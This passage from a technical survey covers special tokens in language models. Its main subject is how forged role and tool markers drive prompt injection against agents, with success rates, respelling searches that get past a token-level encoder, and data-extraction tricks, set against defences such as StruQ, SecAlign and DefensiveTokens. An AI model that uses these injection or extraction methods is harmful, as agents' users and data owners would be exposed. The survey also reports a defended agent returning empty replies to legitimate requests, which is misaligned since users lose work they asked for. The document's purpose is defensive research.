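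Zhan and colleagues repeated the character-by-character split and measured Qwen3-8B's behavior. Success in the harmful-action cases fell by 54 points compared with a version with the same number of tokens. When they measured a probability much as Deng and colleagues had, it fell only from 99.998% to 99.860%. On Llama 3.1, the same measurement fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. They attribute the earlier null result to a measure that was already close to 100%.

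When a probability is near 100%, softmax can hide a large change in the model's scores. With two possible tools, a lead of 12 in the scores gives the first tool a probability of 99.999%, and a lead of 7 still gives it 99.9%. Zhan and colleagues also measure the probability after forcing the model to start a tool call, so their measure misses cases in which the model would have reasoned first and done something else.

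Their reply doesn't reproduce the original measurement exactly. Deng and colleagues describe reading the probability of the token that opens a tool call, while Zhan and colleagues read the name of the tool. Deng and colleagues also used a different attack, a template that forges an assistant reply followed by a user request. When Zhan and colleagues tried a block with that order on Qwen3-8B, it succeeded 94.4% of the time in the matched condition and 94.7% with subwords, so the encoding may make no difference for this form of attack on this model. On Llama 3.1, though, the two conditions differed by 54.6 points with the same block, so the null result doesn't hold across models.

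Deng and colleagues are also right that the markers' appearance matters on Qwen3-8B. Zhan and colleagues capitalized the first letter of each marker, which keeps its length and token count the same but makes its spelling differ from a real marker's. The table compares the effect of this change with the identity gap, in percentage points for harmful actions. Both versions in the capitalization test use subwords, and a negative number means the capitalized version worked better.

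| Model | Success lost when reserved ids become subwords | Success lost when the subword marker gets a capital letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.0 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | −3.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 60.0 | 4.1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 58.6 | 0.3 |

Of the five models, only Qwen3-8B is affected more by the marker's spelling than by its ids, and it is the model Deng and colleagues chose for their analysis. On Llama 3.1, when the real ids were missing, the attack succeeded less often the more closely the marker resembled the real one: 52.0% with plain role labels, 46.1% with an invented marker of the same length, and 40.2% with the real spelling in subwords. A general preference for tag-like syntax would produce the opposite order.

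### Do models infer roles from style?

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models identify the speaker mainly from the text's style. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal vectors. They used the same passages of web text for all five roles and changed only the role markers around them, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

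They then took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages into tool turns. On four models, the classifier still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role at most 20%, which suggests that the markers don't determine how the model represents a text. In a separate conversation about gardening, the model's own reasoning was still recognizable as reasoning after the researchers removed every marker.

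These scores also predicted whether an attack would work. Ye and colleagues placed the same command in 212 wordings, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the classifier rated least like user text and 70% of the time in the group it rated most like user text. The relationship also held among wordings that claimed the same role, which makes it less likely that a wording raised the score and the success rate for unrelated reasons.

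Their main experiments set a genuine tool marker against the style of the text inside the turn. They don't compare a forged marker encoded as its reserved id with the same marker split into subwords. Zhan and colleagues made that comparison without changing any characters, so style can't explain the gaps of 39 to 66 points they found.

Style helps explain the attacks that need no markers. Plain instructions succeeded about half the time on Llama 3.1 and up to 58% of the time on Seed-OSS-36B. But Ye and colleagues also claim that a model cannot distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role. GLM-4.5 is a counterexample, because the same forged system turn succeeded 71.5% of the time with reserved ids and 11.1% without them. The two teams tested different models, and the only family they share is Qwen3, whose smaller model relied most on the text.

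Natural-sounding text can therefore make a model treat data as an instruction, and a reserved marker can greatly strengthen that effect. How much each contributes depends on the model and the form of the attack.

### Hosted models and real tools

All the identity gaps come from open-weight models on servers that the researchers controlled. With a hosted model, an outsider can send a forged marker and see how the model responds, but can't see which ids it received. The service may reject the marker, split it or pass it on as a reserved id.

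Forged templates work on some hosted models. Chang and colleagues tried templates from open-weight models on GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AgentDojo, the gpt-oss template raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, while the best template for Gemini raised it only from 8.2% to 10.3%. Each of the three was most vulnerable to the template of an open-weight model from the same company. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that each company's hidden template is similar to its open one. On InjecAgent, however, none of the three was most vulnerable to the template from its own company. The match on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence about what the hidden templates contain, and it doesn't show whether the models responded to reserved ids or to familiar-looking text.

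Deng and colleagues report an average success rate of 79.76% on AgentDojo over seven closed models, compared with 38.46% for Chang and colleagues' method in the same test. They also examined 942 commercial agents and found 70 vulnerabilities, including ways to run commands and extract private data. This is evidence that the danger extends beyond simulated accounts, but the count doesn't show how often a typical attempt succeeds or which token ids were involved.

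Comparisons between studies also need care. Zhan and colleagues note that their 71.5% success rate on GLM-4.5 matches an earlier figure from Chang and colleagues, but that figure comes from a version of the attack with a long invented dialogue. The simpler version, which is closer to Zhan and colleagues' attack, succeeded 57.3% of the time. For Qwen, they compare their 8-billion-parameter model with results from a 235-billion-parameter one. Neither mismatch affects the identity gaps, because each gap compares the same model on the same cases. A company that hosts a model could make that comparison on its own model, since it controls the tokenizer.

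## Other special tokens that switch a model's behaviour

Role markers indicate who is speaking. Other special tokens affect what kind of text a model writes, whether it answers at all, or how well it works. Developers trained models to respond to some of these tokens in this way, while others have effects that nobody planned.

### Control codes, sentinels and pause tokens

In CTRL, a language model that Salesforce released in 2019, a control code at the start of a text sets its style, content or task. The model learned the probability of a text $x$ given its code $c$:

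$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trace the idea to a 2016 machine translation system. A control code can be an ordinary word, so it isn't always a special token in the strict sense. It works for much the same reason as a role marker, because in training it always came before one kind of text.

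T5, a Google model from the same year, learned to fill gaps marked by numbered special tokens called sentinels. For example, the training program might replace "slow but moving" with the first sentinel and "excellent" with the second in "It was a slow but moving film with an excellent cast". The model must then write the first sentinel, "slow but moving", the second sentinel, and "excellent". Unlike [MASK] in BERT, one sentinel can stand for several words.

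Pause tokens give a left-to-right model more computation before it answers. The software adds several pause tokens after the prompt and ignores the model's predictions until the last one. Each token adds a position where every layer can process the prompt, and the model can use the results through attention when it produces the answer. Samragh and colleagues added mask tokens to a left-to-right model, which also create extra positions, but their software uses the predictions at those positions as proposed words.

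### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues wanted to let operators adjust how readily a model refuses without retraining it. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on conversations in which every reply started with either a new refuse token or a new respond token. The refusals came from CoCoNot, a dataset with about 10,000 requests that a model should decline for reasons such as being unsafe, incomplete or impossible to answer. They added about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble those requests but which the model should answer.

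At the start of a reply, the model gives the refuse token a probability. The software writes that token if

$$p(\text{refuse} \mid \text{prompt}) > T$$

where the operator chooses the threshold $T$. The model then continues from whichever token is there. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model writes the refuse token and explains that the author was H. G. Wells. With a high threshold, it writes the respond token and gives a false date.

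The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. Jain and colleagues report the wrong refusals and the F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of the 1,000 requests that the model refused. The rate at which the model answered requests it should have refused is an approximation calculated from those two numbers.

| Training and threshold | Wrongly answered | Wrongly refused | F1 |
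|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal token | 9% | 18.2% | 0.918 |
| One refuse token, ordinary sampling | 7% | 13.3% | 0.940 |
| One refuse token, T = 0.1 | 4% | 22.8% | 0.938 |
| Five refuse tokens, ordinary sampling | 8% | 11.6% | 0.935 |
| Five refuse tokens, T = 0.1 for two of them | 6% | 11.9% | 0.946 |

Lowering the threshold for the single token mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Jain and colleagues say that wrong refusals doubled, but for that model they rose by a factor of 1.7. The better setting depends on which error is worse for the operator.

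Using a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for only two kinds reduced wrong answers and hardly changed wrong refusals. But Jain and colleagues chose that threshold using the same requests they used to measure the result, so the improvement is probably somewhat smaller on new requests.

The contrast examples made a bigger difference than the token. Without them, the model refused about a third of the harmless requests whether or not it had a refuse token.

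Neither token fully determines the reply. In one test, 97% of the replies that started with the refuse token were refusals, but so were 14% of those that started with the respond token. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker could also use the switch by placing the respond token at the start of a reply, though they expect a hosted service to prevent this. A2D uses the end token as the refusal signal for diffusion models, so developers don't need to add a new token.

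### Why the first token attracts attention

Some models work very badly without a beginning-of-text marker, even though it seems only to mark a boundary. Each layer computes attention in several parallel units called heads, and the weights in every head must sum to 1. When nothing in the text is relevant to a head's function, the head must still assign its weight to some token. In left-to-right models this is often the first token, which every later position can access. Researchers call a token used this way an attention sink.

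The first token contributes very little information to the positions that attend to it, because the vector they take in from it is short. Attending to it is therefore close to doing nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains how the token attracts so much weight anyway. Apart from position, the weight depends on the dot product of a query vector $q$ at the current position and a key vector $k$ at the first token:

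$$q \cdot k = \lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert \cos\theta$$

The key is short too, but its angle $\theta$ to the queries is small enough to make the product large.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the sink is useful because it limits how much repeated attention mixes information between positions. Too much mixing makes the positions' vectors too similar. When they changed one word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", it affected the other positions much more if they had removed the beginning-of-text marker.

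Larger models have more of these sinks. By a strict definition, 46% of the attention heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 have one, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version. The 78% is a share of heads, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of all attention.

Barbero and colleagues trained small models with about 120 million parameters to see what happens when the marker is missing. In the table, a head counts as having a sink if, on average, it puts at least 30% of its attention on the first token. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts text.

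| Training | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker not fixed in first place | Marker and text | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Marker not fixed in first place | Text only | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Marker always first | Marker and text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Marker always first | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |

A loss of 2.69 corresponds to choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7.56 to choosing among about 1,900. Removing the marker does this damage because the model has learned to rely on it. A model trained without a fixed first token used whatever token came first as its sink and predicted text just as well.

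Software can also remove the first token by accident when it discards the oldest part of a long text to save memory. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that keeping the first four tokens restored performance, while keeping only one or two restored it partially. The paper attributes this to training, in which these models had no consistent first token and so learned to use several.

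Someone who can only type text usually can't remove a marker that the software adds. If the marker is missing, it is more likely that an operator turned off the setting that adds it without checking how the developers trained the model.

### What a chat model writes in an empty user turn

In a chat model's training data, a user's message always follows the opening of a user turn, so if the software sends the model only that opening, the most likely continuation is a plausible user request and then an end-of-turn token. Users don't normally see this because the software fills in their turn with what they typed.

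Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, used this behaviour to make training data. They repeatedly sent Llama 3 the opening of a user turn and sampled a new request each time. They put each request into the full chat template and saved the model's reply. This produced 3 million pairs from the 8-billion-parameter version, at an estimated $0.12 per thousand, and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version, at an estimated $1.10 per thousand. Nearly all the computing time went into the replies. With the smaller model, the requests took about an hour and a half on four GPUs and the replies took 50 hours.

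Next, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 300,000 filtered pairs from the larger model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the fine-tuned model won 25.1% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. Meta's chat version, trained on more than 10 million examples, won 22.9%. A model fine-tuned in the same way on the best of the other public datasets won 14.6%.

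The Magpie model scored 47.9% on school mathematics, much lower than the 71.7% scored by Meta's version. Few of the sampled requests involved reasoning. Xu and colleagues added a system prompt to obtain 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning, and mixing these into the training data raised the score to 63.1%.

The simple explanation of why this works is incomplete, because developers often exclude users' messages from the training loss, so the model is never directly trained to predict them. Xu and colleagues say the method still produces good requests in that case. They suggest that the model implicitly memorizes what requests look like, but leave this for others to test.

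### Recovering private training examples

A model that writes requests like those in its training data might be copying some of them. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* using OLMo 2, whose developers published the 939,000 examples they used for its first stage of chat training. The researchers gave the 13-billion-parameter version an end-of-text token and the opening of a user turn, generated a million samples, and searched the training set for the closest match to each.

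Barbero and colleagues measured closeness with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. They counted a match above 0.95 as memorized. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question, its correct answer and its worked solution, but changed the wrong options. The embedding score was 0.986, while a score based on matching characters was 0.699, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of the memorized text the model outputs.

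That estimate depends on what counts as a copy. The researchers chose the 0.95 cutoff by hand after reading examples. A common type of exercise with new numbers might score highly even if the model never memorized a particular question. The arithmetic example is more convincing because the numbers in its question are the same.

The template made the samples somewhat closer to the training data. Their average best score was 0.892, compared with 0.857 when the researchers supplied only the end-of-text token. The second score is also high, so the role marker isn't the only reason the model writes text close to its training data.

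The recovered data was also useful for training. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model on about 930,000 extracted samples and compared it with a model they had trained on the original data. The model trained on extracted data scored higher on three of eight benchmarks and came within a point of the other model on three more. It scored 4 points lower on a mathematics test and 16 points lower on a test of following precise instructions. The team used Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the samples, so some of the quality may come from Gemini.

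The researchers also found copies of training data from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model trained this way, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This is surprising because the rewards don't directly teach the model to repeat the questions. The probability of the model generating some questions rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$ during training, but the researchers don't know why.

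A company that publishes a model's weights but keeps its chat training data secret may therefore reveal part of that data. For most companies, the harm would be commercial, since a competitor could reuse examples that were expensive to produce. It would be more serious if the data contained customers' conversations or personal records. Training one model on another's output can also pass on some of the original examples, even if nobody tries to extract them.

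Barbero and colleagues tested only open models. Users of a hosted service can't normally send an unfinished user turn. They might be able to imitate one with forged markers, but Barbero and colleagues didn't test this.

### Tokens that the model barely learned

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, often from different text than the model later trains on. A string that was common in the tokenizer's data gets its own entry in the vocabulary even if it rarely occurs in the model's data. A famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". When researchers asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, to repeat it, the model replied "Distribute".

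A token's input vector gets useful updates only when the token appears in the training text. Otherwise the vector stays near its small random starting value, or moves toward zero if the training method steadily shrinks unused weights. The later layers then receive a vector they were never trained to process.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to find such tokens automatically. In models that store separate input and output vectors, they look for input vectors with unusually small lengths. Other models use one table for both, so the method relies on the output vectors. Each training step lowers the scores of tokens that aren't the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed in a similar direction, and their output vectors become alike. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of a set $R$ of entries known to be unused and measure the distance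 of every other entry from that average:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} e_r, \qquad \text{distance}(v) = 1 - \frac{e_v \cdot u}{\lVert e_v \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

They then take the 2% of tokens that look least trained and prompt the model to repeat each one. If the token's probability always stays below 1%, they count it as confirmed as under-trained. They also tested every token in OLMo, and 175 of the 191 that failed were in this 2%.

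| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

GPT-NeoX has few such tokens, probably because its developers built the tokenizer from the model's training data. Qwen1.5 adds many entries to a tokenizer that OpenAI built for its own models. More than four-fifths of the Qwen1.5 tokens tested failed, so there are probably others outside the 2%.

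When one of these tokens appears in a prompt, the model may replace it with an unrelated word, repeat itself or produce garbled text. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of them and then failed to distinguish the original string from the wrong one they had written. One rare character seemed to make GPT-4o end its reply. These models are old, and changing the tokenizer can remove a particular faulty token, as apparently happened between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.

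Developers often leave special tokens unused on purpose. Land and Bartolo expected mask tokens in left-to-right models to be untrained, but many had evidently appeared in the training data. They suspect that the data included code and guides about language models, and that the tokenizer turned the markers in that text into reserved ids. A developer who gives such a token a new function can't assume that the model has never seen it.

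They also found that StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has no token for one of the bytes used to encode text. When that byte occurs, the tokenizer substitutes the end-of-text token. Someone could therefore insert this control token without typing it out, and a filter that looks only for its spelling would miss it.

### Sticky tokens in search models

Search systems often turn each text into a single vector and rank documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, describe tokens that disrupt this comparison. When someone inserts several copies of a sticky token into one of two sentences, their similarity moves toward a value typical of the model, whatever the sentences mean. Formally, a token $t$ is sticky if

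$$|\text{Sim}(s_1, I(s_2, t, n)) - u| \le \epsilon$$

for all pairs of sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$. Here $I(s_2, t, n)$ is the second sentence with $n$ copies of the token inserted, $u$ is the average similarity between the model's token vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Chen and colleagues used eight copies and checked the condition on a large sample of sentence pairs.

In one model, $u$ is about 0.8. Suppose a relevant document has a similarity of 0.9 to a query and an irrelevant one has 0.65. If sticky tokens pull both scores to about 0.8, the search can no longer distinguish the documents by similarity.

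The researchers found 868 sticky tokens across 40 models, counting a token once for each model in which it was sticky. About 7% (64) were special tokens, including [CLS], [SEP], [MASK] and [PAD]. The end-of-sequence token was sticky in 12 models. The researchers also list several "unused" tokens from T5-based models, including one that was sticky in eight of those models. The label "unused" is doubtful because these tokens belong to the numbered series that T5 uses as fill-in sentinels.

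To measure the effect on retrieval, they inserted either sticky tokens or randomly chosen ordinary tokens into the test texts. The table shows retrieval scores (higher is better) on two collections.

| Model | Collection | Original | Ordinary tokens | Sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | SciFact | 45.8 | 44.6 | 26.8 |
| sentence-t5-base | NFCorpus | 28.6 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| instructor-base | SciFact | 57.9 | 57.7 | 43.5 |
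| instructor-base | NFCorpus | 30.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| e5-base | SciFact | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| e5-base | NFCorpus | 37.1 | 37.2 | 37.0 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | SciFact | 73.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | NFCorpus | 37.6 | 37.7 | 37.8 |

Sticky tokens cut the first model's NFCorpus score by more than half but hardly affected the last two models. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust, but size doesn't explain the difference, because e5-base is about as large as sentence-t5-base.

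Poor training doesn't fully explain stickiness either. Some sticky tokens are fragments of words from languages that were rare in the training data, but others are ordinary English words such as "human", or special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP], which appear in every input to BERT-type models. In sentence-t5-base, sticky tokens attracted unusually large attention weights, and the gap between them and ordinary tokens grew in the later layers. Unlike attention to the first token in a chat model, this attention clearly changes the result, but the researchers haven't established why these particular tokens attract it.

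## Defences that keep control tokens out of untrusted text

Software can reject or delete a forged role marker when untrusted text arrives, or the tokenizer can encode the marker as ordinary subwords. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, and the software around the model can limit what an agent may do after reading that text.

### Rejecting or deleting markers

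The simplest defence is to refuse any text that contains the spelling of a special token, as tiktoken does by default. This also blocks legitimate text about special tokens, as a Sourcegraph user found with a project about language models. If an agent stops working whenever a web page contains such a spelling, the page's author can easily interrupt it.

Deleting the marker lets the agent continue but changes the text. The defence in *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) includes a filter that removes five reserved strings from untrusted data. The filter runs until nothing changes, because deleting one string can join the text on either side into another reserved string. It also deletes every pair of hash marks, because the team found that they gave attackers a fairly effective substitute for a real delimiter. Two hash marks also start a second-level heading in Markdown, a common plain-text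 format, so the filter alters many documents that have nothing to do with language models.

As Zhan and colleagues point out, a filter that deletes markers can't be reversed, because a marker and an empty string give the same output. A model asked to translate a guide to special tokens would receive the guide without those tokens. The filter also catches only the strings on its list.

### Encoding untrusted text separately

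Zhan and colleagues' alternative, the source-aware encoder, keeps every character and changes only the token ids. It splits the prompt into the untrusted passage and the trusted text before and after it, encodes each part separately, and joins the resulting lists of ids. For the untrusted passage, it uses a copy of the tokenizer without the step that matches special tokens. A marker typed in that passage is therefore split into subwords, while the genuine markers keep their reserved ids.

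This defence requires no training, and decoding the ids gives back the original text exactly. But the software has to keep track of which passages came from outside and pass the ids directly to the model. If it decoded them into one string and tokenized that string normally, the forged markers would become reserved ids.

Zhan and colleagues describe two simpler implementations that fail without an error message. The first turns on the splitting option in Hugging Face's tokenizers, but this still leaves any token not declared special as a single id. The second calls the subword algorithm directly. This avoids the matching step but also skips the stages that prepare the text, so it drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for an emoji. A developer who tested it only on the markers would miss these errors, because the markers consist of plain keyboard characters and come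 out correctly.

Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, needs an extra step because five of its tool-protocol tokens are in the basic vocabulary, so the subword algorithm could produce their ids even with matching removed. For this model, the encoder excludes every division of the text that uses a reserved id and chooses one with the fewest tokens from the rest. At least one division always remains because the vocabulary has a token for every byte.

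The encoder has almost no effect on ordinary text. On three models, it changed no tokens in 545 AgentDojo tool outputs without injections or in 17 InjecAgent tool responses. Agents completed 69.0% of 57 AgentDojo tasks with the encoder and 64.9% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. That test could have missed a drop of several percentage points, but the unchanged tokens are better evidence because they mean the model receives the same input either way. The encoder does change how text that quotes a marker is tokenized, but it keeps every character.

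### How many models the standard option leaves exposed

Zhan and colleagues found that the splitting option left tool-protocol tokens intact in 33 of the 67 tokenizer configurations they surveyed. They encoded every added token with the option on and off. They counted a token only if typing its spelling in a message put its id into the finished prompt and the chat template didn't already put that id there. The second condition makes the count conservative, because it excludes tokens that the template uses, and a forged copy of one of those can still add a false boundary. The affected configurations left between 1 and 19 such tokens intact, with a median of 4.

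| Model | Tool-protocol tokens left intact |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 |
| gpt-oss | 0 |

The figures include the markers around a model's reasoning, which don't carry tool output. But Zhan and colleagues also built a forged tool result using only tokens that the splitting option doesn't split. On the four models they tested, it succeeded 9 to 20 points more often with reserved ids than with subwords. It was weaker than a forged system turn by 18 points on Qwen3-32B and 51 points on GLM-4.5. Turning on the option therefore blocks the more effective markers but leaves less effective ones available.

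### An attacker who avoids reserved ids

A complete encoder can guarantee that no reserved id comes from untrusted text. Zhan and colleagues tested how well this protects against an attacker who changes the spelling of the markers. The table shows the attacker's best success rate, in percent, on InjecAgent's harmful-action cases.

| Model | No defence | Encoder, six fixed respellings | Encoder, after a search |
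|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |

An attacker who searches for respellings regains most of the success lost to the encoder, which looks strong on three of the four models when tested against six respellings chosen in advance. On Llama 3.1, the attack's best success rate is 98.0% without the encoder, 52.8% with the encoder against the six respellings, and 92.2% after the search. The researchers measured the final rates on cases they hadn't used in the search, so the result doesn't come from fitting the attack to the test cases.

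The encoder still works as designed in these tests, since no reserved id reaches the model. But some ordinary tokens have input vectors similar to those of the reserved tokens, and the model can respond to them in much the same way. An operator should still use the encoder, because it stops anyone who copies a published template and adds almost no overhead. A defence against a determined attacker, however, has to change how the model responds to untrusted text.

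### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ combines its filter with a model that Chen and colleagues trained to follow only the instructions in the trusted part of the input. Five new reserved tokens mark the boundaries between the instruction, the data and the response. Each starts with the vector of the word or symbol it replaces, because the team found that fine-tuning alone was not enough to learn a useful vector from scratch.

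Half the training examples are ordinary instructions with correct answers. In the other half, the program adds a second instruction to the data, if the example has any. It sometimes puts a fake response and fake delimiters in front, so that the first task appears to be finished. The correct answer $y_w$ is always the answer to the trusted instruction, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

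where $x$ is the whole input.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 208 texts that contained an injected instruction to print a single word. The table shows attack success for versions of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake response with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Injection rewritten by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
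| Injection optimized with gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The gradient attack requires a copy of the model's weights to calculate how changes to the injected text would affect the output. It also takes a lot of computation, with about 256,000 queries for each text. No hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. In a test of general answer quality against an older OpenAI model, the Llama model's win rate rose from 67.2% to 67.6% with the defence, while Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

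The reserved tokens may have contributed little to this protection. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with ordinary text delimiters and kept the filter, the strongest fake-response attack succeeded 1% of the time, the same as with reserved tokens. Answer quality was slightly lower, at 66.0%. They suggest that reserved tokens might still help against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

They also tried nine variations on the delimiters, such as different capitalization and spelling mistakes. These worked 61% to 93% of the time on undefended models and at most 1% of the time against StruQ. However, the set was fixed, and the test of the encoder showed that an attacker who searches can do much better. StruQ's training might resist such a search, but this experiment didn't test that.

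StruQ also requires the application to supply instructions and data separately. This works for a program that summarizes emails, but in an open-ended chat, users would have to mark which parts of their own messages are instructions.

### Training against the wrong answer

StruQ raises the probability of the right answer but doesn't directly lower the probability of following the injection. In a classifier with two labels, raising one label's probability lowers the other's. But a language model can write an enormous number of answers, so making one more likely may take very little probability from the one the attacker wants.

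Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore gave the model both answers and trained it to prefer $y_w$, the answer to the user's instruction, over $y_l$, the answer to the injection. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r_w$ is the probability of the right answer in the model being trained, divided by its probability in the original model, and $r_l$ is the same ratio for the attacker's answer. The team set $\beta$ to 0.1. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training makes the right answer 100 times as likely and the attacker's answer 100 times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.34.

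In Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the injected answer to −140, and SecAlign to as low as −300. The strongest of three optimized attacks succeeded 89% of the time against an undefended Mistral chat model, 27% against the model with StruQ and 1% against the model with SecAlign. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 97%, 45% and 8%. SecAlign didn't reduce general answer quality on either model.

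Chen and colleagues took those results to suggest that secure language models may be possible, but the protection hasn't carried over to every model. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents attacks that break such defences by exploiting a model's architecture. In later tests by Chen's group, described below, an optimized attack succeeded against SecAlign 65% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 82% of the time on Falcon3.

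### When the defence makes the agent useless

SecAlign's effect on capability also looked worse in larger tests. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, and the model lost much of its ability to act as an agent.

SecAlign's training always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring the last instruction in the input. In an agent, the user's request usually comes after instructions in the system prompt, so the model can ignore the request itself. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to read a file and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply.

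Meta-SecAlign instead puts about half of the simulated injections at the start of the data. It also replaces an old OpenAI model's training answers with answers that the model being defended generates before defensive training. Otherwise, part of the training would teach the model to imitate another model's style. The table compares the two changes on Llama 3.3 70B, with results in percent. WASP is a benchmark for agents that use websites.

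| Measure | Undefended | New answers only | Random positions only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 84.5 |
| WASP tasks completed | 62.2 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 59.5 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| WASP attacks carried out in full | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

The perfect AgentDojo security scores in the middle columns are misleading, because an agent that often does nothing is hard to hijack. The full method's score is more informative, since that agent completed most of its tasks. Oddly, a defence trained on general instructions raised task completion by 25 points over the undefended model. Perhaps the undefended model had trouble with the benchmark's format, and its 59.8% completion rate understates what it can do.

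Chen and colleagues report that Meta-SecAlign also resists optimized attacks better than SecAlign. But in their threat model, they assume that untrusted text can't escape its own message and become a genuine system or user turn, and they rely on the software library that builds the prompt to ensure this. Operators can't take that for granted, because Zhan and colleagues found that vLLM passes typed markers through as reserved ids. A model with this training still needs an encoder that keeps reserved ids out of the data.

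Zhan and colleagues propose using their comparison of reserved ids and subwords to test StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. The results would show whether these defences' training removes the special influence of a reserved id or only teaches the model to ignore attacks that look familiar.

### Defensive tokens that can be left out

Training a defence into a model's weights gives every customer the same balance between security and capability. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, instead add five new special tokens and train only their input vectors. An operator puts the tokens at the start of the input when the data might contain injected instructions and leaves them out otherwise.

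The training uses StruQ's loss and the same kind of examples but adjusts only about 20,000 numbers, and it took an hour on four GPUs. The resulting vectors are much larger than those of ordinary tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values in an ordinary token's vector add up to 34 on average, compared with 4,332 for a defensive token. An operator could not get the same effect by typing any sentence, which probably explains why written warnings in the prompt worked much less well.

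The position of the five tokens strongly affects answer quality. In a comparison test, Llama 3.1 won 28.5% of the time with the tokens at the start of the input, close to the 29.1% it won without them, but only 5.1% with tokens trained for the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens at the start have more control over the output because every later position can attend to them.

On TaskTracker, a set of 31,000 injection tests, the tokens lowered average attack success from about 27% to 0.24% across four models. On InjecAgent, success fell below 3% on three models, but on Qwen2.5 it fell only from 23.5% to 15.8%.

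Optimized attacks remained much more successful. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of a gradient attack in the same study. The attacker knew the defensive tokens' vectors but couldn't change them.

| Model | Undefended | StruQ, all weights trained | SecAlign, small adapter trained | DefensiveTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
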